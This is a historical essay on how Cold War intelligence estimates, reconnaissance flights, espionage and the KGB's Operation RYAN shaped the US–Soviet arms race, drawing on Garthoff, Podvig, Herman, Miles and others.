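In the 1960s American satellites photographed large new missile sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and later elsewhere. The missile, which Americans called the SA-5, could reach very high altitudes. The United States now planned to send its bombers in low, so a high-altitude air defence seemed a poor use of money. Some analysts, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, inferred that the Soviets must intend the SA-5 to stop missiles. The main intelligence estimate held that it was meant to shoot down aircraft, particularly fast, high-flying ones.

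Garthoff thinks the sceptics misjudged what the Soviets were defending against. The Soviets had to consider the air forces of NATO and other neighbouring countries as well as American strategic bombers. In *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, Sayre Stevens of the CIA criticised similar reasoning about another suspected Soviet ABM. A colleague had designed an imaginary system to fit a radar and some radio signals, calculated whether it would work, and then assumed the Soviets were building it.

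Whether the Tallinn sites were ABMs affected how many warheads the United States thought it needed. The Soviets were certainly building one ABM system, around Moscow. If the Tallinn sites were ABMs too, their defence would cover much more of the country. A defence that could intercept hundreds of warheads would weaken American retaliation, and MIRVs were one way to overwhelm it. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a memorandum on American strategic forces, recommended continuing work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and on a MIRVed version of Minuteman. It also proposed developing decoys and other aids for getting past defences, so that they would be ready if intelligence showed the Soviets deploying more ABMs.

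The same fears helped win approval for an American ABM system. In 1967 President Johnson agreed to a small one under pressure from the Joint Chiefs and members of Congress. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara did not want to speed up the race with Moscow, so he publicly presented the system as a defence against China.

The SA-5 turned out to be an air defence missile, and the Soviets never deployed ABMs beyond Moscow. The CIA's 1976 review found that the agencies had overestimated both how many SA-5s the Soviets would build and how willing they were to extend the Moscow system. By then the United States had finished putting MIRVs on its Minuteman force, which carried about 2,200 warheads.

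Doubt about Tallinn helped justify the MIRV programme, but it was not the only reason for it. The Moscow defence system was real, and MIRVs also let the United States hit more targets without buying more missiles. The ability to hit more targets helps explain why deployment continued after the doubt about Tallinn was gone and the 1972 treaty had restricted the defences that MIRVs were supposed to defeat.

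### The SS-9 and the American ABM

In 1969 the argument was about the SS-9, a very large Soviet ICBM. The Soviets had tested a version with three warheads. If each warhead could be aimed at a different silo, a fairly small number of SS-9s might destroy much of the Minuteman force. This possibility greatly strengthened the Nixon administration's case for building an ABM system, later called Safeguard, to protect Minuteman.

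Defense Secretary Melvin Laird stated publicly that the SS-9 had MIRVs. CIA analysts disagreed, and Pentagon officials then argued that the missile did not need them. They said its three warheads would fall in a pattern, or "footprint", that matched the layout of American silos, making it the "functional equivalent" of a missile with MIRVs. McDonald records that the CIA disputed this too, using calculations of the warheads' paths.

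Officials then pressured the estimators. In June Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, to "clarify" a draft that contradicted Laird. The estimators changed the wording but kept the finding. A few months later, according to Garthoff, Laird objected to a paragraph in another draft. The paragraph stated that the Soviets would not find it feasible to build a force that could attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms removed it, reasoning that an earlier estimate already contained the CIA's position, but the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent.

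Within about a year all the agencies agreed that this SS-9 did not carry MIRVs. But the Senate had already let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969, after a tied vote on an amendment to stop it. The first Soviet ICBM with MIRVs was a different missile, which entered service in the mid-1970s. Safeguard became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down.

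The CIA was right about the weapon, but Laird had reason to worry about the future. The Soviets later built MIRVed missiles, and the agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet buildup of the 1960s. Laird was wrong to treat a capability Moscow might acquire as one it had already tested.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics of arms control thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet strength. Some of them sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, and asked for a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The best known of the three outside panels, Team B, studied Soviet strategic objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian.

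Team B had access to the same intelligence as the official estimators. Its members pointed to the growth of Soviet forces, Soviet writing about how to win a nuclear war, and a large civil defence programme. They concluded that Moscow rejected the idea of a stable balance, and that within ten years it might expect to have enough superiority to pursue its aims much more aggressively. The main conclusions soon leaked to the press.

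The official estimate that December was divided. Its main text described the Soviets as seeking a force that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. State Department analysts doubted that Soviet leaders considered this a practical goal. The military intelligence services thought Soviet leaders did consider it practical and expected to dominate the world after a nuclear war. More photographs would not have settled this disagreement, because the agencies already agreed fairly closely on the number of Soviet missiles.

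At stake were SALT II, which Team B's allies opposed, and the next generation of American weapons. Much of the case for those weapons depended on whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy Minuteman in its silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If *r* is the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo, a standard approximation for its chance of doing so is:

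P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose *r* is 300 metres and every warhead works. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86 per cent chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances fall to 32 and 54 per cent. An error of 150 metres in estimating accuracy could therefore decide whether the Minuteman force looked likely to be mostly destroyed or to survive in large numbers.

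Podvig compared the American estimates with test results and other figures in the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee:

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of first MIRVed ICBMs | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| CEP of improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Blast pressure that silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 at most; 150 or less for about 40 per cent of silos |

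In 1981 the agencies estimated that two Soviet warheads aimed at each silo would have a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991. His figures may still overstate the missiles' performance, since the Soviets tested them over a shorter distance than they would have flown in a war.

Team B was wrong about other weapons too. Garthoff found that the team had expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when there were only 235, and a mobile ABM system that never appeared. It also worried about a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence for one as ominous. Garthoff had worked on the SALT negotiations and strongly disliked the exercise, but these errors do not depend on his opinion of it.

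Soviet intentions are harder to establish than missile accuracy. Podvig found that Soviet planners gave priority to hardened silos, mobile missiles and warning systems, all of which would help them retaliate, and abandoned a guided warhead that would have been much better for destroying silos. This is strong evidence against the idea that they were preparing a first strike. Still, Team B had some basis for its complaint about earlier estimates. Several months before it met, the CIA's own reviewers had concluded that the estimates of the 1960s did not convey how determined the Soviets were to build forces that could fight a nuclear war.

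Garthoff and Podvig differ on how much Team B changed the official estimates. Podvig believes it influenced how the estimates described Soviet aims. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small. He attributes the most damaging change, the higher estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, to analysts' conclusions from new Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978, and the timing supports him on this point. Team B probably mattered more outside the agencies, where its conclusions helped those who warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Minuteman missiles would be exposed to attack.

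That fear shaped American weapons programmes. Podvig links it to the MX, a large and accurate new ICBM, and the Trident II submarine missile, both of which could threaten Soviet silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible because the United States also had submarines and bombers. It still recommended building the MX and putting it in existing Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been a main argument for a new missile.

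### Forecasts that were too low, then too high

Wohlstetter based his argument that American exaggeration did not drive the arms race on figures he published in 1974. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given since the early 1960s with the missiles and bombers the Soviets later deployed, and found that most were too low. The intelligence estimates Garthoff collected support him on ICBMs:

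| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators thought a smaller force would satisfy Moscow's need for deterrence when the Americans, who also said they wanted deterrence, were building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

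Wohlstetter's evidence disproves the claim that Americans always exaggerated Soviet strength, but his period began after the missile gap and so left out the largest overestimates. He counted missiles and bombers, while in the same years the agencies forecast too many Soviet ABMs and expected Soviet MIRVs too soon. A low forecast also doesn't prove that the United States was building without regard to the Soviet Union, since McNamara deliberately bought a margin above the threat he expected. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) repeated Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but accepted that each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons.

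The low forecasts also contributed to the alarm that followed. Having missed the buildup of the late 1960s, analysts used its pace as a guide to the future, but the Soviets never deployed missiles that fast again. The CIA's 1989 audit found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected them to replace more than 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, and they replaced less than 60 per cent. Of 17 new weapon systems, the agencies expected 10 to arrive earlier than they did and one to arrive later.

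Satellites could not correct these errors quickly, because the forecasts were about weapons that did not yet exist. Each programme looked plausible on its own, but by 1982 CIA analysts had noticed that the Soviets could not build them all without a huge and unlikely increase in spending. The analysts did not know which programmes to remove from the forecast. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but Garthoff records that the other agencies' estimate went out without it.

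The CIA made a similar mistake about Soviet military spending. From 1976 it estimated that spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and officials under Carter and Reagan cited the figure as evidence that the United States was falling behind. In 1982 its analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 per cent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The burden was still heavy. The CIA put military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of the Soviet economy, which Garthoff thinks was almost certainly too low.

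The agency gave the new growth figures to Congress in 1983. They were inconvenient for the Reagan administration, which was asking for larger defence budgets, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, stopped mentioning the subject.

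## When did the spying itself make the other side less secure?

Spying could harm the country being watched even when it produced an accurate estimate. American aircraft near or over the Soviet Union looked like attacking bombers to Soviet radar operators. These flights damaged diplomacy, but there is little evidence that they changed what the Soviet Union built. American analysts counted missiles in photographs, and planners used the same photographs to choose targets. This search for targets probably did more than the flights to shape Soviet weapons. Soviet agents stole the design of the American atomic bomb, which sped up the race most directly, probably by a year or two.

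### Flights that looked like attacks

Listening stations abroad could not pick up some of the Soviet Union's short-range radio signals, so the West sent aircraft and ships to listen from close by. Herman describes aircraft packed with equipment flying every day along the edges of the Warsaw Pact. Most stayed in international airspace, where Soviet fighters routinely came up to look at them, but others crossed the border. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that crews of the RB-47, a reconnaissance version of the B-47 bomber, looked for gaps in Soviet radar coverage and darted inland to take photographs. One crew flew 450 miles inland to photograph the Siberian city of Igarka.

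Some crews set out to cause alarm, because Soviet air defences revealed more when they reacted. One American recalled flying straight at Sevastopol, the naval base on the Black Sea, "to tickle the Soviets a little and create more activity". The aircraft turned back while its crew listened to the radio traffic. Officers on the ground could not know it would turn. Herman points out that they also had to fear a surprise attack, particularly in the years when the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers permanently in the air.

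In 1950 Soviet air defence units began attacking aircraft that came near the border. That April their fighters shot down a US Navy patrol aircraft over the Baltic. Counts of the losses differ, partly because it is not always clear which aircraft were collecting intelligence. Herman cites more than twenty American aircraft shot down between 1947 and 1960, twelve of them reportedly intercepting signals. *Dedication and Sacrifice*, published by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, counts thirty Soviet attacks on reconnaissance aircraft over several decades, thirteen of them successful. Seventeen Americans died in one of these attacks in September 1958, after their C-130 strayed over Soviet Armenia. The crew may have confused Soviet radio beacons with Turkish ones on similar frequencies.

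The camera balloons of early 1956 caused more trouble than their few useful photographs were worth. The US Air Force said they were for weather research. The Soviet Union protested to Washington and to the countries that had allowed the launches, and displayed captured balloons and cameras to the world's press in Moscow. Eisenhower stopped the project after about a month because he decided that the balloons gave the Soviets "more legitimate grounds for irritation" than the results could justify. The balloons also helped the United States map Soviet air defences. Each carried a 91-centimetre steel bar, which by chance matched the wavelength of a common Soviet radar. The bar resonated when the radar struck it, and this helped Western listening posts find several radars they had not known about. The posts also learned at what heights Soviet fighters could intercept, which helped in planning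 U-2 flights and would have been just as useful to a bomber crew.

CIA officials assured Eisenhower that the Soviets would barely notice the U-2. The agency's scientific intelligence office warned in May 1956 that the CIA should assume the flights would be detected, but the programme's managers seem to have paid little attention. Soviet radar picked up the first flights that July, and Moscow complained about a "twin-engine medium bomber". Film from the flights showed Soviet fighters below the aircraft, climbing towards it and falling away. Eisenhower told Allen Dulles that he had lost enthusiasm for the flights. If the Soviets had done the same to the United States, he said, "the reaction would be drastic". He had understood from the start how the flights would look, so he had insisted on an unarmed aircraft with a civilian pilot.

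### The Paris summit

Eisenhower allowed occasional flights to continue, and on 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile exploded just behind Gary Powers's U-2 at 70,500 feet near Sverdlovsk. Another missile from the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter trying to intercept Powers. The CIA assumed no pilot could survive such a crash, so the US government announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing in Turkey. On 5 May Khrushchev said his forces had brought down a spy plane, but did not mention the pilot. Two days later, after Washington had repeated its story, he revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed.

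Eisenhower took public responsibility for the flights on 11 May. Five days later he met Khrushchev and the British and French leaders in Paris for a long-planned summit. Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower replied that he had suspended the flights and would not resume them, but he refused to apologise, and the meeting collapsed. His planned visit to the Soviet Union was also cancelled. On 1 July Soviet fighters shot down an RB-47 that was collecting signals off the Kola Peninsula. The Americans said it had been over international waters. The Soviets captured two survivors.

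The leaders had planned to discuss Berlin, disarmament and a nuclear test ban at the summit. They might have agreed on very little, since they were far apart on Berlin. Khrushchev could have treated the U-2 flight as a minor matter, but it gave him a grievance that Eisenhower could not deny. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not sign a partial test ban until three years later. Of all the incidents involving reconnaissance aircraft, this one is the most likely to have delayed an arms agreement, though nobody can show that the summit would have produced one.

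### Did the flights change Soviet weapons?

The Soviet Union built an enormous air defence system, including the missile that brought Powers down. Its fighters had failed to reach the U-2 for almost four years, which must have strengthened the case for missiles that could. But Moscow had larger reasons to spend on air defence. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, the RAND Corporation analysts Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall traced the spending to memories of the German invasion. The Soviet Union also had a separate air defence service with great influence inside the military. And it would have needed a defence against the large American bomber fleet even without the spy flights.

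The flights had a clearer effect on how Soviet forces behaved. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Kamchatka and Sakhalin in the Soviet Far East, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet officers mistook the airliner for another intelligence flight. They had not properly checked what it was, but decades of American reconnaissance had made the mistake easier to make.

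The Reagan administration then released recordings of the Soviet pilot, whose transmissions American intelligence had intercepted. *American Cryptology*, an NSA history, calls this a "tremendous foreign policy coup". Eisenhower had done something similar in 1959 with a recording of the pilots who attacked the C-130. The Reagan administration used the 1983 recordings to accuse the Soviets, who were already unusually afraid of an American attack that year. Garthoff, whom Herman quotes, thought each side turned its worst assumptions about the other into accusations that nobody could prove or disprove. He believed the episode undercut some tentative steps towards better relations.

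Herman concludes overall that such activities "reinforced each side's adversary images, but did not create them". He calls them small print compared with the main threats of the Cold War. That seems right for the period as a whole. Soviet leaders had seen the West as hostile long before the first overflight, and the American nuclear force gave them more reason for fear than the flights did. The flights mattered most when they went wrong at a bad moment, as one did two weeks before the Paris summit.

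### From a photograph to a target

Counterforce planning depends on knowing where the rival's weapons are. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence for this purpose was far better than most experts outside government believed.

The US Air Force was collecting such information well before the U-2 flew. In Project Wringer, it questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Strategic Air Command used their descriptions of factories and military sites to choose targets. Its planners later requested many of the overflights. By 1960 Marshall, who had seen the intelligence, could write that Soviet bombers had no ground alert and took six to eight hours to load. He concluded that they were "just sitting ducks" in a surprise attack.

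The limited first strike that Kaysen and Rowen sketched in 1961 relied on the same kind of knowledge, by then supplied partly by satellites.

In the interviews published by the National Security Archive, nearly all the former Soviet officials said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Some cited satellite pictures of American missile silos as evidence. The silos had relatively thin covers and stood close to one another and to their control centre, so they looked unlikely to survive an attack. The Soviet high command inferred that the Americans meant to fire the missiles before an attack could reach them. This was a poor guide to what American presidents wanted, but it was not absurd, because American war plans did include an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

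### What the Soviets did to protect their missiles

In the 1960s Soviet military leaders thought their forces were so vulnerable that they could hardly retaliate after a surprise attack. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, and others therefore wanted to be able to strike as soon as they saw the Americans preparing to attack. Later in the decade political leaders insisted on an alternative, and ordered the military and industry to harden the silos and improve the warning system.

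Podvig describes a fierce Soviet argument from the late 1960s into the early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". One side was content with the cheap, exposed missiles of the 1960s, which were of little use except in a first strike. The other side, which won, wanted missiles that could survive an attack. The older silos could withstand a blast pressure of only about 30 pounds per square inch. By 1979 the Soviets had rebuilt more than 800 silos, about 330 of which could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch. They also set off nuclear explosions to test how radiation affected their missiles, found that the electronics were the weak point, and spent years redesigning the guidance systems.

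Hardening silos had limits, so the Soviets also built mobile missiles. They abandoned an early model under SALT II, but in 1985 they began deploying the Topol, a single-warhead ICBM carried on a large truck, which Americans called the SS-25. By 1990 they had 288 Topols, along with 33 larger missiles on trains.

At sea, American intelligence had a more direct effect. The first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail into the Atlantic to threaten the United States. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy was listening with microphones on the sea floor. Differences in temperature and pressure create a layer of water that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or American submarines then searched the area. An American submarine could sometimes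 follow a Soviet one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing.

In the 1970s the Soviets introduced submarines with much longer-range missiles. These submarines could hit the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect them and the microphones worked badly. Long and Green, drawing on the naval analyst Owen Coté, think Moscow took the American threat to its submarines seriously partly because it had a spy ring inside the US Navy. If so, the Soviets learned from their own spying how well American spying worked, and changed their deployments in response.

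The United States adapted in turn. It built ships to tow long lines of microphones nearer to Soviet waters, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. In July 1985, the year the Topol entered service, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile weapons. According to an NSA history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force. The Pentagon also worked on a stealthy drone that would fly over Soviet territory and track the missiles, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

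The American navy's success against the early submarines is well documented, but much less is public about the mobile missiles. The NSA history's two pages on them are blacked out. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they wrote "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked.

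Their evidence also doesn't show that reconnaissance alone drove the Soviet programmes. Silos can't move, so after Corona Moscow had to assume the Americans knew where its silos were. That knowledge became more dangerous as American missiles grew more accurate and carried more warheads. Podvig also thinks the inertia of the Soviet arms industry explains more of the buildup than any strategy does. Still, a country has little reason to put missiles on trucks unless it expects the enemy to find and attack fixed ones.

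### Did harder targets make both sides safer?

Many strategists would say that the Soviet response was good for everyone, because a government that can retaliate after any attack has no need to fire first in a crisis, and its rival has nothing to gain by attacking. The Soviet record partly supports this. Military leaders were keenest on pre-emption when they thought they could not retaliate, and Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, after a decade of work on making the force able to survive an attack. But the interviewees also said that Soviet commanders had come to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors detected an attack, which created a different danger because sensors can be wrong.

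American analysts often saw stronger Soviet silos as a threat. Officials in Washington were comparing what each side would have left after a nuclear exchange, so a stronger silo added to their measure of Soviet power just as a new missile would. In 1978, American analysts estimated that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet silo-based missiles could survive an American first strike. Podvig's figure for 1979 is about 300. The overestimate added to the fear of a "window of vulnerability" and helped justify more accurate American missiles, which put the Soviet silos in more danger.

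The two superpowers kept competing even when both could retaliate. Milne (2017) argues that a durable balance was technically possible by the early or middle 1960s, but that neither side came to accept being vulnerable. Green's later explanation, discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, is that the ability to retaliate was more fragile than most theorists believed, so it was rational to keep seeking an advantage. The 1991 START treaty described "strategic stability" as a shared interest, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side used its own version of the idea to push for the limits it wanted.

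Survivable forces probably made war less likely, because they gave leaders in a crisis a reason to wait, but they did not make the competition cheaper. The Soviet ICBM total hardly changed in the 1980s, since mobile missiles replaced older ones. The pressure on Soviet missiles therefore affected their type and cost more than their number. Mobility also made arms control harder, because a missile that military planners cannot find may also be missed by the satellites inspectors use to count missiles. The missile displays under the 1987 treaty were a sensible way around this problem, since they did not reveal where the missiles would go in a crisis.

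### Stealing the bomb

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project gave Moscow a weapon design. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information about it. The bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium have to squeeze it evenly from every side at once. This was one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos, and knowing the solution saved Soviet scientists from trying other approaches.

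The Soviets still had to check the stolen information and make the plutonium. They were short of uranium at first, and they needed mines, a reactor and a chemical plant that no spy could supply. On 29 August 1949 they exploded a close copy of the American bomb. Historians usually think espionage saved them one or two years. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet programme, judged that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. His view is supported by their 1951 test of their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. *The CIA and Arms Control* likewise says only that the stolen secrets made it easier for Stalin to get his first bomb.

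The test came about two years earlier than Western governments had expected, and it ended the American monopoly. Officials in Washington began arguing over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. That spring his officials wrote NSC-68, a policy paper calling for a rapid military buildup.

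The theft probably affected the timing of these decisions more than their direction. A Soviet test in 1951 or 1952 would have raised the same questions, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, would have pushed up American military spending anyway. But a year or two mattered in a race that was just beginning, and better information could not undo the Soviet bomb the way it could correct a mistaken estimate.

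The discovery of the spying caused further alarm. Fuchs's arrest became public in early February 1950, days after Truman's order. Herman thinks Fuchs's case, along with that of Alger Hiss, a former State Department official just convicted of lying about his Soviet contacts, may have contributed to the hard line of NSC-68. Military advisers also warned that Fuchs might have given the Soviets a head start on the hydrogen bomb, since he had taken part in early American discussions of it. In March Truman approved a faster programme. The design Fuchs knew about turned out not to work, and American scientists did not find a working one until 1951.

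## Did Operation RYAN feed Soviet fear of attack in 1983?

RYAN was a Soviet-led intelligence project to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. It probably fed fear inside the KGB, the Soviet state security service, because headquarters told officers abroad to look for signs of an attack and report them even if they had doubts. But the project was unfinished in November 1983, when NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, and no known document shows that RYAN reports convinced Soviet leaders an attack was coming. The leaders had other reasons to be afraid, especially the American missiles about to arrive in West Germany. Nobody has traced any Soviet decision to build a weapon back to RYAN.

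### Why the KGB went looking for signs of war

The men who ran the Soviet Union in the early 1980s remembered Germany's surprise attack of June 1941. Its senior commanders had come of age during that war and seen the consequences of being unprepared, according to *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (Miles, 2020), which draws heavily on Warsaw Pact archives. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who secretly worked for the West reported that his KGB colleagues were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983. He thought the feeling was "almost visceral, not intellectual", according to a CIA history that Jones summarises in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013).

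The memory of 1941 was a poor argument for collecting more signs of war, because Stalin had received plenty of warnings that year and refused to act on them.

The new American missiles gave Soviet leaders a more practical reason to fear an attack. NATO planned to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and slower cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, partly in response to the Soviet SS-20 missiles already aimed there. In January 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told a West German politician that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes (National Security Archive, 2018). A missile from the United States took about thirty. Washington gave the Pershing II's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to hit Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500, which would have been enough. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, told his Warsaw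 Pact colleagues that the new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", an attack that would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation.

Satellites and radar can detect a missile only after launch, so a six-minute flight would leave very little time to respond. Andropov therefore wanted spies to notice the decision to attack, or preparations for it, days or weeks earlier.

Andropov headed the KGB from 1967 until 1982. In secret speeches to its officers in March and May 1981, he said their main objective was "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". This instruction matches RYAN's later aim, though he did not use the project's name in the text of the May speech. The National Security Archive found both speeches in the KGB's Ukrainian archive and published them in 2018. They confirm much of what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had written about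 how the project began.

It is less clear whether Andropov expected an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, head of the East German secret police (the Stasi), that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to dictate terms without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who thought an attack could come at any moment. Mastny, in the volume by Herman and colleagues, adds that Andropov had an ideological reason to fear war, because he believed capitalism was in crisis and Marxist theory taught him that capitalists might start a war to escape one.

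### What officers had to watch for

Most accounts date RYAN from Andropov's speeches in 1981. But *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), a study of recovered Stasi files, dates it from 1979, when it began as a project to test computers in intelligence analysis. In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact intelligence services agreed to work together on early warning.

On 17 February 1983 KGB headquarters sent a RYAN directive to its London station. Gordievsky, who worked there, later smuggled out a copy. He said stations in other Western countries, Japan and parts of the Third World received the same orders. The directive set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out, for example, where government leaders would go in a war and how much blood was in blood banks. For two of the tasks they had to report at least every two weeks. Headquarters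 warned them that the West might prepare an attack "under the guise of maneuvers, training". An officer who took this warning seriously could not dismiss suspicious activity just because NATO called it an exercise.

By November 1984 the KGB had a much fuller catalogue of indicators, which the University of Maryland Digital Archive holds in translation. Miles describes four groups:

- **Political and military.** Officers would look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, several former presidents arriving in Washington at once, officials abruptly leaving dinners together, and extra maintenance on ICBMs.
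- **Intelligence.** They would look for more Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries, new travel restrictions on Warsaw Pact diplomats, and embassies destroying large numbers of documents.
- **Civil defence.** Signs included inspections of fallout shelters, large blood drives, and museums closing to move their collections to safety.
- **Economic.** Signs included banks moving major assets to neutral countries such as Switzerland, and farmers slaughtering livestock on a large scale.

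Some of these signs were sensible to watch. A country preparing a nuclear strike might well move its leaders or change how it handled its missiles, and the CIA was compiling its own list of Warsaw Pact indicators in 1985. But car parks fill up and blood drives take place for many reasons, and an officer outside a ministry had no good way to tell which reason applied.

Spies could not easily weigh all these signs against each other, so the KGB wanted a computer to do it. Its scientists hoped to combine reports from many countries fast enough to recognise a surprise attack before it began. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a KGB computer model with a different function. The model compared the overall strength of the two sides to show when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified.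 Business Insider quotes the Board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements in the model's database. The KGB may have worked on both functions, but a comparison of strength could show only that the Americans were getting ahead, not that they were about to attack.

### A research project that already had officers in the field

Miles argues that RYAN was still mainly a research and development project in 1983. An institute of KGB scientists managed it, rather than one of the departments that ran spies, and until early 1985 officials usually called it a "problem" rather than an operation. The list of indicators was also unsettled. Mielke complained early in 1983 that it was too narrow, and the KGB and its allies did not complete the final list of 292 until 1986.

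In October 1983, about a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, discussed the project with his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf. Miles quotes Kryuchkov admitting that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The National Security Archive, citing their talks that month, says some KGB officers abroad already had assignments and were reporting every two weeks.

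The two remarks are compatible, because some officers were already sending in signs of attack before the computer system and the final list existed. Colom Piella concludes that RYAN did not begin operating until 1984 and so could not have reported an attack during Able Archer. His conclusion is convincing for the full system he describes, with agreed indicators and central processing. But KGB headquarters could still have received alarming reports from its stations in 1983 and read them without a computer.

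### How a demand for signs could produce them

American reviewers described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious. It could have worked like this:

1. Headquarters told its stations that a surprise attack was a real danger and listed the signs to look for.
2. Officers looked, and found some of them. Lights were on late in a ministry, or a base had tightened its security.
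3. Many officers doubted that these things meant war. But Gordievsky wrote that they had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it".
4. Headquarters received similar reports from several capitals. They looked like independent confirmation, although every officer was answering the same question and leaving out much of what seemed normal.
5. Headquarters became more worried and asked for more.

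The length of the list made this worse. Suppose the KGB watched 292 indicators, and each had only a 2 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any fortnight. Stations would report about six false signs every fortnight. If the indicators were independent, less than 1 per cent of fortnights would pass without a false sign. Headquarters could have allowed for these if it had known how many to expect in ordinary times, but it had only just begun asking.

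The telegram at the centre of the Able Archer story may be an example. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations about an alert at American bases and suggested it might be the start of preparations for a first strike. Two weeks earlier a truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, which gave American commanders an ordinary reason to tighten security.

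American military operations also made the reports easier to believe. In April and May 1983, three US aircraft carriers and their escorts, about 40 ships in all, held an exercise in the Pacific. Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. An American signals intelligence history, which the National Security Archive quotes, says such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Amid this tension, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner that September.

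False KGB reports had influenced Soviet leaders before. In 1979, according to Mastny, KGB officers in Afghanistan sent unfounded reports that the Americans were directing the country's leader, Hafizullah Amin. In the Politburo, the top leadership body, members who already wanted to intervene were looking for a pretext, and the Soviet Union invaded that December.

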